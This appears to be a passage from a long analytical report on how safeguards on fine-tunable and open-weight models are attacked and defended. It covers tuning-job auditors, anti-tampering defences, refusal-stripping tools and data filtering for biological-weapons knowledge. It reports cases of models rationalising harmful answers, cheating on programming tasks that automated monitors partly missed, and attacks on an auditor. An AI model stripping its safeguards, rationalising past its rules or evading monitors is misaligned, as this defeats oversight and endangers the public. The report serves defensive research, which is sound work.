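The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless jobs for each set of tools. If the true rate were 3%, 100 audits would still produce one false alarm or none about one time in five. Even at 1%, most flagged customers would be innocent, as with flags on chats. If one job in 1,000 is malicious, the auditor would flag about 18 harmless jobs for every malicious one it caught.

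The attacks also came from published research and were not designed to defeat this auditor. Egler and colleagues tried to distract it and failed, but they expect a sophisticated adversary might succeed. They used Sonnet 4 partly because the safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to work with some of the material. A provider that wants to audit tuning jobs with its best model may need a version with relaxed safeguards.

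### Filtering the answers and keeping logs

The filters around a hosted model matter more after tuning, because the model may no longer refuse anything. In the worked example, the classifier was already the safeguard that hindered the group most. The customer's training can't change a separate classifier. A probe that reads the model's internal signals is less certain to keep working, since the training may alter those signals. The audio experiments are encouraging because the tuned models could still detect harmful requests, but a provider should check its probes on tuned models before relying on them.

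Output classifiers have the same limit as data screening if they judge one answer at a time. The survey of fine-tuning security describes a 2024 attack on GPT-4 that defeated data screening, safety examples added to the training data, a test of the tuned model and output classifiers. The attack disguised its harmful content, so all four defences could fail for the same reason. A year later, Egler and colleagues' auditor could often work out disguises of this kind from the training data. Providers can therefore expect to detect some old attacks as their auditing models improve, but only if they have kept the material to audit.

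That is a good reason to keep logs. If the provider stores the training file, the job's settings, the tuned model and later conversations, it can compare jobs across accounts and search past jobs when someone discovers a new attack. But customers often tune models on confidential data and may not want the provider to keep it. Microsoft's automatic checks store only the final verdict on whether a customer may deploy the model, which protects privacy but gives investigators little evidence.

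Logs of failed jobs need careful reading as well. Someone who submits a file, fails the check, changes a few examples and submits it again may be probing the filter. But Microsoft's error message tells customers to fix the data and try again, which is almost the same thing. A reviewer would have to look at what changed between the two versions.

### A shrinking service

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting new tuning customers. From 2 July, existing customers could start a job only if they had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start one. Customers can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. Tessl, a software company, reported on its blog that OpenAI justified the change by saying its newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning, so the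 stated reason was not safety.

The closure still acts as strict vetting, since a group with no history as a customer can no longer start a job. It leaves behind tuned models that passed whatever tests OpenAI ran at the time. OpenAI holds their weights, so it could retest them with better methods, which would be worth doing for as long as customers can use them.

Microsoft offers tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud and is withdrawing it more slowly than OpenAI. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced that existing customers could keep training GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and use the results until the end of March 2027. For GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini, training will last until the base model retires, and customers can use their tuned models for another year. OpenAI plans to shut down its own tuned versions of o4-mini on 23 October 2026. In April,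 Microsoft (2026) extended reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to more than 13 cloud regions, at lower prices. A group turned away by OpenAI could therefore still try Microsoft, which makes Microsoft's checks more important.

Google has gone furthest in letting customers tune its strong models. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, customers could tune five Gemini models in November 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it treated as Google's flagship. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) reported in June that Google had added Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, though the Pro model was still 2.5. Some newer models may be available only on request. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asked for permission to tune 3.1 Flash-Lite because only the 2.5 models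 were listed as options.

Anthropic offered less fine-tuning than OpenAI or Google. In the institute's November 2025 list, customers could fine-tune only one Anthropic model, the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock.

Most of these are not their providers' most capable models, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the time. That limits what an attacker could gain by removing their refusals. It also means most of the evidence on attacks and defences comes from models much less capable than today's best, so a provider that offered fine-tuning of a flagship model would have to test its safeguards again.

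### Hosted tuning of open models

Cloud companies also tune models whose weights anyone can download. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers tune Llama 3.1 by adjusting all the weights or training a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*). A host can screen data, test the result and filter answers just as OpenAI does, but a customer it rejects can download the same model and tune it elsewhere.

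So the host's screening is useful only to the extent that going elsewhere is more trouble. If the group could strip a model's refusals on rented machines for $200, perfect screening by every host would cost it only $200 of a budget of up to $30,000. It might not need to spend even that, because someone else may already have shared a stripped copy.

Skill may be a bigger obstacle than money. Google Cloud advertises its managed tuning as a way to avoid setting up specialised chips, managing checkpoints and writing training code, all of which an untrained group would struggle with. Screening by hosts therefore makes more difference for very large models, which few people can run themselves, and for jobs that need a lot of training. Removing refusals doesn't need much training, but restoring deliberately removed knowledge may. So a host that wants to prevent serious misuse should look especially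 for large files of specialist biology and ask the customer what they are for.

The host's tests help honest customers in any case. A school that fine-tunes an open model as a homework helper can weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and a test may catch this before pupils use it.

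## Open weights: what durable refusals and values still do

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can download them and train the model on their own or rented machines until it does what they want. They don't need a host, which could turn them away. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that there are few ways to defend an open-weight model and many ways to compromise it. The developer can still build protection into the weights before release, either by removing dangerous knowledge or by making the model's refusals and values hard to train away.

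### One move against many

The developer acts only once, before release, and the attacker then chooses the data, the training method and the number of steps. An attacker who fails loses only computing time and can start again from the original file. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the developer can't solve this by training for longer, since the attacker picks a budget after seeing the defence. A hosted service would flag many of the failed attempts by the small group seeking help with a pathogen, but nobody would flag them if the group ran the model at home.

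The attacker needs a model that both answers harmful requests and keeps its general ability. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and sorted them into two groups. "Anchoring" defences try to stop the model from learning to answer harmful requests, while "self-destruction" defences allow that learning but try to make it ruin the model's general ability.

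### Blocking harmful learning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced an anchoring method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It rehearses the attack before release:

1. The developer starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, which doesn't have to be durable yet.
2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps.
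3. The method measures how far the attack succeeded and estimates which change to the original weights would have made it fail.
4. It makes that change, with a penalty for any loss of ordinary ability.
5. It repeats this with other simulated attacks, 750 times when the aim is to suppress hazardous knowledge and 100 times when the aim is to protect refusals.

In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

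a × (the average of T(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + b × R(θ)

T is low when the attacked copy is still safe, R is low when the model keeps its general ability, and a and b set the balance between them. When the researchers chose T to maximise the attacker's error, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they got better results with a T that made the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about every next word, and the protection lasted for the whole simulated attack.

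In 2024 tests, TAR largely kept fine-tuning from restoring Llama-3-8B's knowledge of hazardous biology. The undefended model answered 70.5% of a set of related multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Averaged across 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR version scored 35.2%, while a version treated with an earlier unlearning method scored 64.9%. But TAR also cut the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked on the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

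Those results have not held up well in later tests. Zloczower and colleagues describe a re-evaluation that overturned some of the original conclusions by changing details of the attack, such as the random seed or the learning-rate schedule. Hossain and colleagues attacked the published TAR model. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's on a scale from 0 to 1, but it scored only about 0.18 on a test of general ability, compared with about 0.45 without the defence. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. When they rebuilt TAR on three models, it reduced average harmfulness slightly on one and had no effect on the other two.

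### Making harmful training ruin the model

A self-destruction defence called CTRAP also simulates an attack, but it aims to make the attacked copy unusable. While the developer trains the model to be safe and useful, the method takes one harmful training step on a copy. It then adjusts the original weights so that the copy would answer ordinary conversation with only a fixed error token. If this works, the released model behaves normally, but an attacker who trains it towards harm ends up with a model that refuses nothing and can't hold a conversation.

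Another method, SDD, uses training data to teach the model to meet harmful requests with fluent answers about something else. Later harmful training has to undo that habit, and doing so is supposed to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

This strategy is attractive because the developer doesn't have to stop the attacker from making progress, but the trap has to trigger at the right moment. CTRAP trains against a single simulated fine-tuning step, although a real attacker can take thousands.

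### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested this directly in 72 fine-tuning runs, all of which left the defended model more harmful than at release. They tested six defences, covering both strategies, on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each run went through 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs three times at one of three learning rates, which took 3,375 steps, and they measured harmfulness at 21 points. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with increases from 0.022 to 0.520.

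These are three of the runs at the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness, from release to end | General ability, from release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine trains a model to keep refusing while its internal signals are disturbed. The attack undid this training and left the model more capable than before. CTRAP's trap reduced capability somewhat, but fell far short of the collapse it is designed to cause.

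VAA was the only defence that held, and it did so on only one of the four models, Zephyr, where it kept harmfulness low at every learning rate. It disturbs the weights during safety training and gives extra attention to the examples the model handles worst. The defended Zephyr had an ability score of 0.425 before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, so the developer would have given up more than a third of the measured ability. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose under attack, but ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. Each run used a single random seed, and the attacks were limited to 3,375 steps, so nobody knows whether VAA on Zephyr would survive 10,000.

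Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to each defence being built to resist only a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. Enough further training exceeds those limits.

TamperBench, a test suite by Hossain and colleagues, varies the attack itself, whereas this experiment varied the attack's length. For most combinations of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general ability score by no more than a tenth. In the worst case, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on the same harmfulness scale. Size didn't help, since a model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.86 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93. The researchers also rebuilt seven defences on three models, and none of them held up against full-strength attacks. Two of them destroyed nearly all of the Llama models'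 general ability, yet the models still answered harmful requests.

These scores measure how usefully a model answers a broad mix of harmful requests. They don't show that it knows enough to help with a pathogen, which depends on what it learned in pre-training.

### How much can a developer slow the attacker down?

Many of these defences try to delay attackers, and *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much delay is possible as an optimisation problem. Training moves the weights downhill on a surface that represents the model's error on the attacker's data. The developer could slow the descent by trapping the model in a dead end, by starting it far from the bottom, or by making the surface so sharply curved that only tiny steps are safe. Dead ends are rare in large networks and very hard to find. Starting far from the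 bottom is little use as a defence because a pre-trained model is already close to a good solution for most tasks, so the developer is left with increasing the curvature.

SpecDef greatly increases the curvature of the model's loss while leaving its answers almost unchanged. Applying it to a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds. At a high enough setting, nearly every ordinary fine-tuning run tested broke the model instead of retraining it.

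They also proved that the protection can't last. Suppose the developer inflates the relevant quantity to M. An attacker who knows how, and who accepts a model k times as large, can bring it down to

M^(1/k)

If M is 10,000, a model four times as large brings it down to 10. If the developer raises M to a million, the attacker needs a model six times as large. Each further hundredfold increase in M adds only two to that multiple. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, and Rosati and colleagues conclude that future defences will have to work in some other way. The attacker needs expertise and more computing power, so these methods hold back novices much more than experts, but this helps only as long as experts don't share the results.

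They also tested ten earlier defences by counting the training steps needed to bring each model back to a score of 60% on the hazardous biology questions. At one ordinary learning rate, nine of the ten defences lasted between 23 and 70 steps, compared with 20 for a model with no defence. The tenth, which was to filter the model's training data, lasted far longer.

Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't imply resistance to simpler tampering either. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards built against harmful fine-tuning remained brittle under attacks that take fewer resources and involve no training.

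### One person strips the model and everyone can download it

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to remove them themselves. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May. The count leaves out models altered in other ways, and it probably includes many versions of the same few originals. Free software can now remove refusals automatically in a few minutes. The head of an AI security company told NPR that this used to be work for a senior employee at a leading lab and that a $400 laptop is now enough, though that can only be true of small models.

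People who strip refusals from open models don't necessarily intend harm. The developer of one tool for doing this told NPR that a few companies decide what is acceptable and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". Someone with that motive will put in the effort, publish the result openly and not fear the police.

Once someone shares a copy of a model with its refusals and values stripped out, others don't have to pay to strip it themselves. In the earlier worked example, undoing refusals cost $100 and undoing durable values cost $3,000. If an enthusiast pays that $3,100 and publishes the copy, the total bill for a group seeking help with a pathogen falls from $83,100 to $80,000 if the developer also removed the hazardous knowledge, and from $3,100 to zero if not. Durable values therefore mainly delay this group until somebody publishes a good stripped copy. For a popular model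 the delay may be short, because so many people are ready to try making one.

Nobody knows how many people run such copies, but internet scans give some idea of the scale of self-run models. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, reports 293 days of scanning for servers that run Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. It counted 175,108 such servers open to the internet in 130 countries, with about 23,000 producing most of the activity. At least 201 used standard "uncensored" instructions that tell the model to ignore its guardrails. Vicens's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports that the researchers could see the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of these could enable harm.

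These numbers cover instructions given to a model, so they leave out servers where someone has altered the weights and so needs no special instructions. They also leave out computers that can't be reached from the internet. But the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, with smaller models close behind. A model of that size with its refusals removed is more useful for scams and spam than for a weapons programme.

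Hosting sites could take down models stripped of their refusals, and NPR notes that Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. But researchers also use such models to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. The tool's developer is already working to keep the tool available if the sites act.

### Do values last longer than refusals?

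Refusals may be especially easy to train away. A model that has learned only which requests to turn down has a narrow habit that a little training can replace. Unwillingness that came from a broader character might be harder to remove, because the attacker would have to change much more of the model.

Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal signals that correspond to traits. Researchers can push the signals along them to make a trait stronger or weaker. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions found early in pre-training still work on the finished model, and concludes that post-training only adjusts how strongly a trait is expressed. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to instil character early, but less so once an attacker can make the same adjustments.

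Several studies have tested whether instilled values survive later training, mostly on harmless data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model whose behaviour had been shaped through its pre-training text kept the gains after further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, one of which had also been trained on documents about its intended character before its safety training. Further training on harmless data eroded the good behaviour of both versions, but less in the one trained on the documents. This result comes from a single run.

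The type of later training matters too. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers instilled compassion for animals in a model and then fine-tuned it. The model scored below one that never had the compassion training after fine-tuning on general helpfulness, and about the same as that model after fine-tuning on code. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews similar work and calls the evidence mixed, because some effects last through reinforcement learning while others disappear when developers train the model to reason.

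Harmful training is the harder test. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for fifteen traits, including honesty, caution and openness to correction, using 5% of its reinforcement learning data. They then fine-tuned both this model and a version from before the reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

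| Test | Fall without the trait training | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health advice, professional version | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned the bad medical advice almost as well as the comparison model did, but its bad behaviour spread less to other subjects. The traits may not be the reason, because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, and a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's behaviour harder to change. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

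*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tests something closer to the attack that matters here. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, to have a character based on five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and preferring certain cheeses. The original model had no such cheese preference, so that rule made the effect of the training easy to measure. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of disguised requests, up from 8%, compared with 60% for the versions with the trained character. By 120 steps the two were about level. When the researchers kept rewarding the character on some of the other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

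In a control experiment, a version trained on every rule except the one against harm resisted for about as long. This weakens the case for values, because the delay apparently came from the extra training and had little to do with what that training taught.

The rules still affected how the models reasoned. Before giving a harmful answer, the models with a trained character argued 92% of the time that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did so 34% of the time. Reminding the models of their rules did not restore their refusals. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the models with a trained character learned to cheat, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. Some of their character did survive the training on harmful requests, which made them barely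 more inclined to lie, unlike the original model.

Together, the two harmful-training studies suggest that an attacker can restore the particular behaviour they train for, while traits they don't target hold up better. None of these studies tested whether someone with unlimited training time could remove a large, highly capable model's refusal to help with weapons. *Open Character Training* (2025) reports that trained personas stayed in character much more consistently than simpler versions, but it tested them under pressure in conversation, not under further training.

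### The best case for durable values

Durable values matter because of the users who aren't trying to remove them. Most people who use an open-weight model never modify its weights. Many don't know which model they are using, because a company has built it into a product. These users are in the same position as someone with chat-only access, except that the company may be small and run no filters. The model's default behavior may then be their only protection.

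The open servers that SentinelLABS found are a similar case. Outsiders can use them without paying or logging in, and nearly half of the servers can use software tools as well as write text. A stranger who finds an unmodified model on such a server is roughly in the position of a chat user with no provider watching. Terms of use and monitoring do nothing there, but a model trained to refuse to help with a break-in might still refuse.

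The best evidence that durable refusals help open-weight models comes from harmless fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals by accident. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, individual developers, companies and hospitals download and fine-tune these models. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called CRL, which separates a model's internal signals for harmful and harmless content. After harmless fine-tuning, average harmfulness was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. After malicious attacks, it was 0.85 with or without CRL.

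They also tried a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data, which is closer to what a careless customer might do. A defence called Booster, which trains a model so that harmful training steps teach it less, cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned its settings to this attack. On one Llama model, it cut harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. It was useless against the full-strength attack. Rosati and colleagues similarly consider slowing harmful training worthwhile for preventing accidents, but say it offers only limited guarantees against motivated attackers.

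Durable values probably help least against casual misuse, but they still help. A person who asks for help in a moment of anger will usually ask whichever model is already installed. Finding a copy with its safeguards stripped out takes a few minutes and the knowledge that such copies exist, and some people will calm down or lose interest before they find one. A terrorism researcher told NPR he was worried by how cheerfully some stripped models encourage people who ask about bombs. A model with decent values can refuse the request without encouraging the person, which matters most for someone who has nobody else to talk to.

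All of this limits how much a developer should give up for durability. Jagadeesh and colleagues' trait training improved results on most of the alignment tests with no measured loss of ability, while refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which is a reasonable tradeoff. TAR's loss of ability is not worth accepting, because honest users would be left with the weaker model permanently while a determined attacker would start from a different one. A developer should also test its own model with its safeguards removed before release, since somebody will remove them. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, public disclosures in 2025 gave no sign that leading open-weight developers did this thoroughly.

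### Licences and usage terms

A developer can also attach conditions to the download. Among the models in Zloczower and colleagues' experiments, Meta's Llama models are released under Meta's own community licences, which prohibit certain uses. Qwen3 and Mistral's 7B model use Apache 2.0, and Zephyr uses the MIT licence. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that let people use, change and share the files for almost any purpose as long as they keep the legal notices. Publishing a stripped copy of an Apache 2.0 model normally breaks no licence term, so the developer can't use the licence to demand its removal.

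Enforcing even a strict licence requires someone to notice a breach, identify who is responsible and take them to court. SentinelLABS says published weights behave like any other software, which people copy, alter and build into systems the developer will never see. It couldn't determine the network type for 19% of the servers it found, let alone who ran them.

Licences do work on people with something to lose. A company with lawyers, customers and a registered address will read the terms, and a breach gives the developer grounds to sue. Zloczower and colleagues attacked the models with harmful examples from a public collection that allows only non-commercial use. They note that they complied with the licence, but an attacker using the same collection would not have checked it.

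A licence does not settle the developer's responsibility either. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that under US-style negligence law, a developer whose model people can easily customise to cause serious harm may have failed to take reasonable care. Vicens reports that when Reuters asked Meta about its responsibility for the misuse of open models, a spokesperson declined to answer and pointed to the company's protection tools and its Responsible Use Guide. A guide can help a school or hospital set up a model safely, but the group seeking help with a pathogen is already planning a crime that carries a long prison sentence, so breaking a licence adds nothing to its legal risk.

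## Open weights: removing dangerous knowledge

Refusals, trained values and licences all leave dangerous knowledge in the published weights. A developer can instead try to release a model that lacks that knowledge. Safeguards researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rate selecting training data as one of the two most important ways to manage the risks of open-weight models. The other is audits in which testers get full access to the model.

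### Filtering before training, unlearning after it

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered their models' training data in two stages. They had a language model compile a list of terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. A keyword search then kept every training document that contained fewer than two of those terms, about 92% of the total. They scored the rest with a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, and removed those above a threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

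The researchers also built a simpler filter that skips the classifier and drops every document the word search catches, because they would rather remove too much than too little. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set.

Filtering whole documents is coarse, since an article on growing vegetables without soil may contain a single sentence about salmonella. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology, as a safe stand-in for removing weapons knowledge. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, so it can distinguish a virus in a patient from a computer virus. They either left a flagged token in the training text without training the model to predict it, or replaced it with a placeholder.

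Token filtering removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering did, with less damage to knowledge of biology. When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the compute.

Filtering can mislead honest users, because a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it. One of Rathi and Radford's models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The developer can train such a model to refuse questions it can't answer, and this worked well after token filtering. The model with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and rarely refused ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary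 questions almost as often as medical ones.

Unlearning starts from a finished model. RMU trains the model until its internal activations become noise on the unwanted subject but stay the same elsewhere. Another method, MaxEnt, trains it to make its predictions on that subject as uncertain as possible. Either method is far cheaper than training a new model, and a developer can use it after discovering that a finished model has dangerous knowledge. But fine-tuning easily reverses the unlearning.

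When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical articles, the RMU model needed only a thirteenth as many tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model as the model trained with placeholders did. It needed about two-thirds as many as the model trained on filtered documents, so this cruder filtering may not be much harder to undo than unlearning. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that worked on the *Deep Ignorance* project, argues in its summary that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only where users reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors.

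Filtering also works better at removing facts than at preventing harmful behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this difference exists because abuse doesn't require precise knowledge, whereas a laboratory technique appears in only a few documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily work it out.

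### Ten thousand steps of harmful training

To test how well filtering holds up, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using filtered data for some of them. The models had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters each. For comparison, the researchers also treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals on unwanted text.

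Their test consisted of harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and matched the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated abilities.

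The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the filter's word list. They went through the documents twice, for about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own business is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

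The filter gave no protection when the missing facts were in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers that a layperson could answer only with the paper's abstract, and the filtered models did well when given it. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, and combining it with filtering covered the weaknesses of each. But no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

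The untrained group would still have to find the right paper, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could also read the results without a model. But the model can explain a difficult paper that the group would have trouble understanding alone.

The researchers also tried to misinform models, rather than only keep them ignorant, by training them on false biology that another AI had written by altering the real documents. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about the style of biology to guess better.

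The experiment's main limitation is that its models were weak. The researchers stopped developing the unfiltered model once it scored 50% on the standard biology test, and they trained none of the models to hold a conversation. A much more capable model might work out more of the missing material from the remaining data. Filtering can also be less thorough in practice. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed weapons-related material from the training data of an Anthropic model. Its score on a test of harmful knowledge, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33%, and the model kept its useful abilities.

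### What it costs to undo the filter

Fine-tuning for ten thousand steps is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a type of data-centre chip, and published cost estimates range from about $50 to $200. The $50 estimate comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They interpret the 17 hours as covering all four fine-tuning runs in the experiment, so one run that adjusts every weight would need about 10 chip-hours, which cost $50 at $5 an hour.

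Charging all 34 chip-hours (17 hours on two chips) to a single attack, at $5 or $6 an hour, gives roughly the higher estimate. Both estimates are approximate. The researchers stopped at 10,000 steps, so a full recovery might take longer, but they acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost. A better attack might also need fewer steps.

Both estimates cover only computing. In the earlier worked example, restoring the removed knowledge cost an invented $80,000, which put the open-weight model beyond the group's $30,000 budget. Replacing that figure with $200 lowers the total cost of undoing refusals, durable values and filtering to $3,300. The filter would then stop the group only if finding the data and the skill to use it cost at least another $26,700.

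The researchers who created the documents O'Brien and colleagues trained on reported spending over $200,000 on those documents, similar datasets and the accompanying tests. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good fine-tuning data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. They got their own data for free because others had already made it. They also say that the relationship between the effort spent on such data and its effectiveness is poorly understood.

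### Does a larger model cost more to restore?

O'Brien and colleagues' model has 6.9 billion parameters, and the models that worry biosecurity researchers most may be a hundred times larger. Each step of fine-tuning costs more on a larger model, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it uses. If a model with 690 billion parameters needed the same number of tokens, the cost would rise from $50 to $200 to between $5,000 and $20,000, but whether it would need the same number is an open question.

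Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied this in October 2026 with protein language models, neural networks that learn to predict missing building blocks in protein sequences, much as chatbots learn to predict words. Biologists use them for tasks such as estimating how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and someone could misuse the models to help design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

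Filtering had a larger effect on the larger models. The test of mutation effects compares a model's predictions with laboratory measurements, and a perfect ranking scores 1. From the smallest to the largest size, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the score of a model trained without viral sequences rose by 0.071. On other proteins, the two improved by almost exactly the same amount. Filtering mostly affected performance on the virus families whose data was missing, with little effect on the others.

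The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed and recorded how much computing it took to match the unfiltered model at predicting viral proteins. The table converts this to dollars at their rate of $4 an hour for an H100, an older data-centre chip. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations.

| Parameters | Computing needed to recover | Approximate cost |
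|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

So undoing the filter cost at most about $80, but the cost rose faster than model size. A 20-fold increase in parameters made recovery 32 to 83 times as expensive. The researchers trained each model only once, and they tested only one way of undoing the filter, so cheaper ones may exist. They also trained for fewer steps than the original developers of this type of model, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped.

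The result seems to contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Both studies found that filtering takes more away from larger models. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a proportion of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each proportion measures. Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more training data, as developers normally do, so the total they divided by grew with the model. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. The proportion can therefore fall in one experiment and rise in the other even if the computing needed to recover the knowledge rises in both. If a model took 100 times as much computing to train as a smaller one and needs half the proportion to recover,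 the attacker still needs 50 times as much computing.

The studies also differ in subject, since one removed medicine from English text and the other removed viruses from protein data. Larger models learn more from each example, which helps the attacker, but filtering also takes more knowledge from them, which leaves the attacker more to restore. In the protein models the second effect was stronger. Nobody has shown that the same holds for language models of the size that developers release today. The absolute cost of restoring the knowledge matters to a group with a fixed budget, and the evidence suggests it is probably higher for larger models.

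### How long a price barrier lasts

Computing also gets cheaper, so a safeguard that costs $10,000 to undo when the developer publishes the model will cost less each year, and the developer can't strengthen it afterwards. For a barrier to be worth at least B dollars after t years, when costs fall by a factor of r each year, undoing it today has to cost

B × rᵗ

By common estimates, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year. Better algorithms are estimated to cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, so the cost of that result falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year (1.4 × 3). The table shows how much a barrier would have to cost to break now for it to still cost $10,000 to break in three years, compared with the $50 to $200 it costs to undo O'Brien and colleagues' filter.

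| Costs fall each year by a factor of | Over three years | Barrier needed today | Multiple of the $50–200 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
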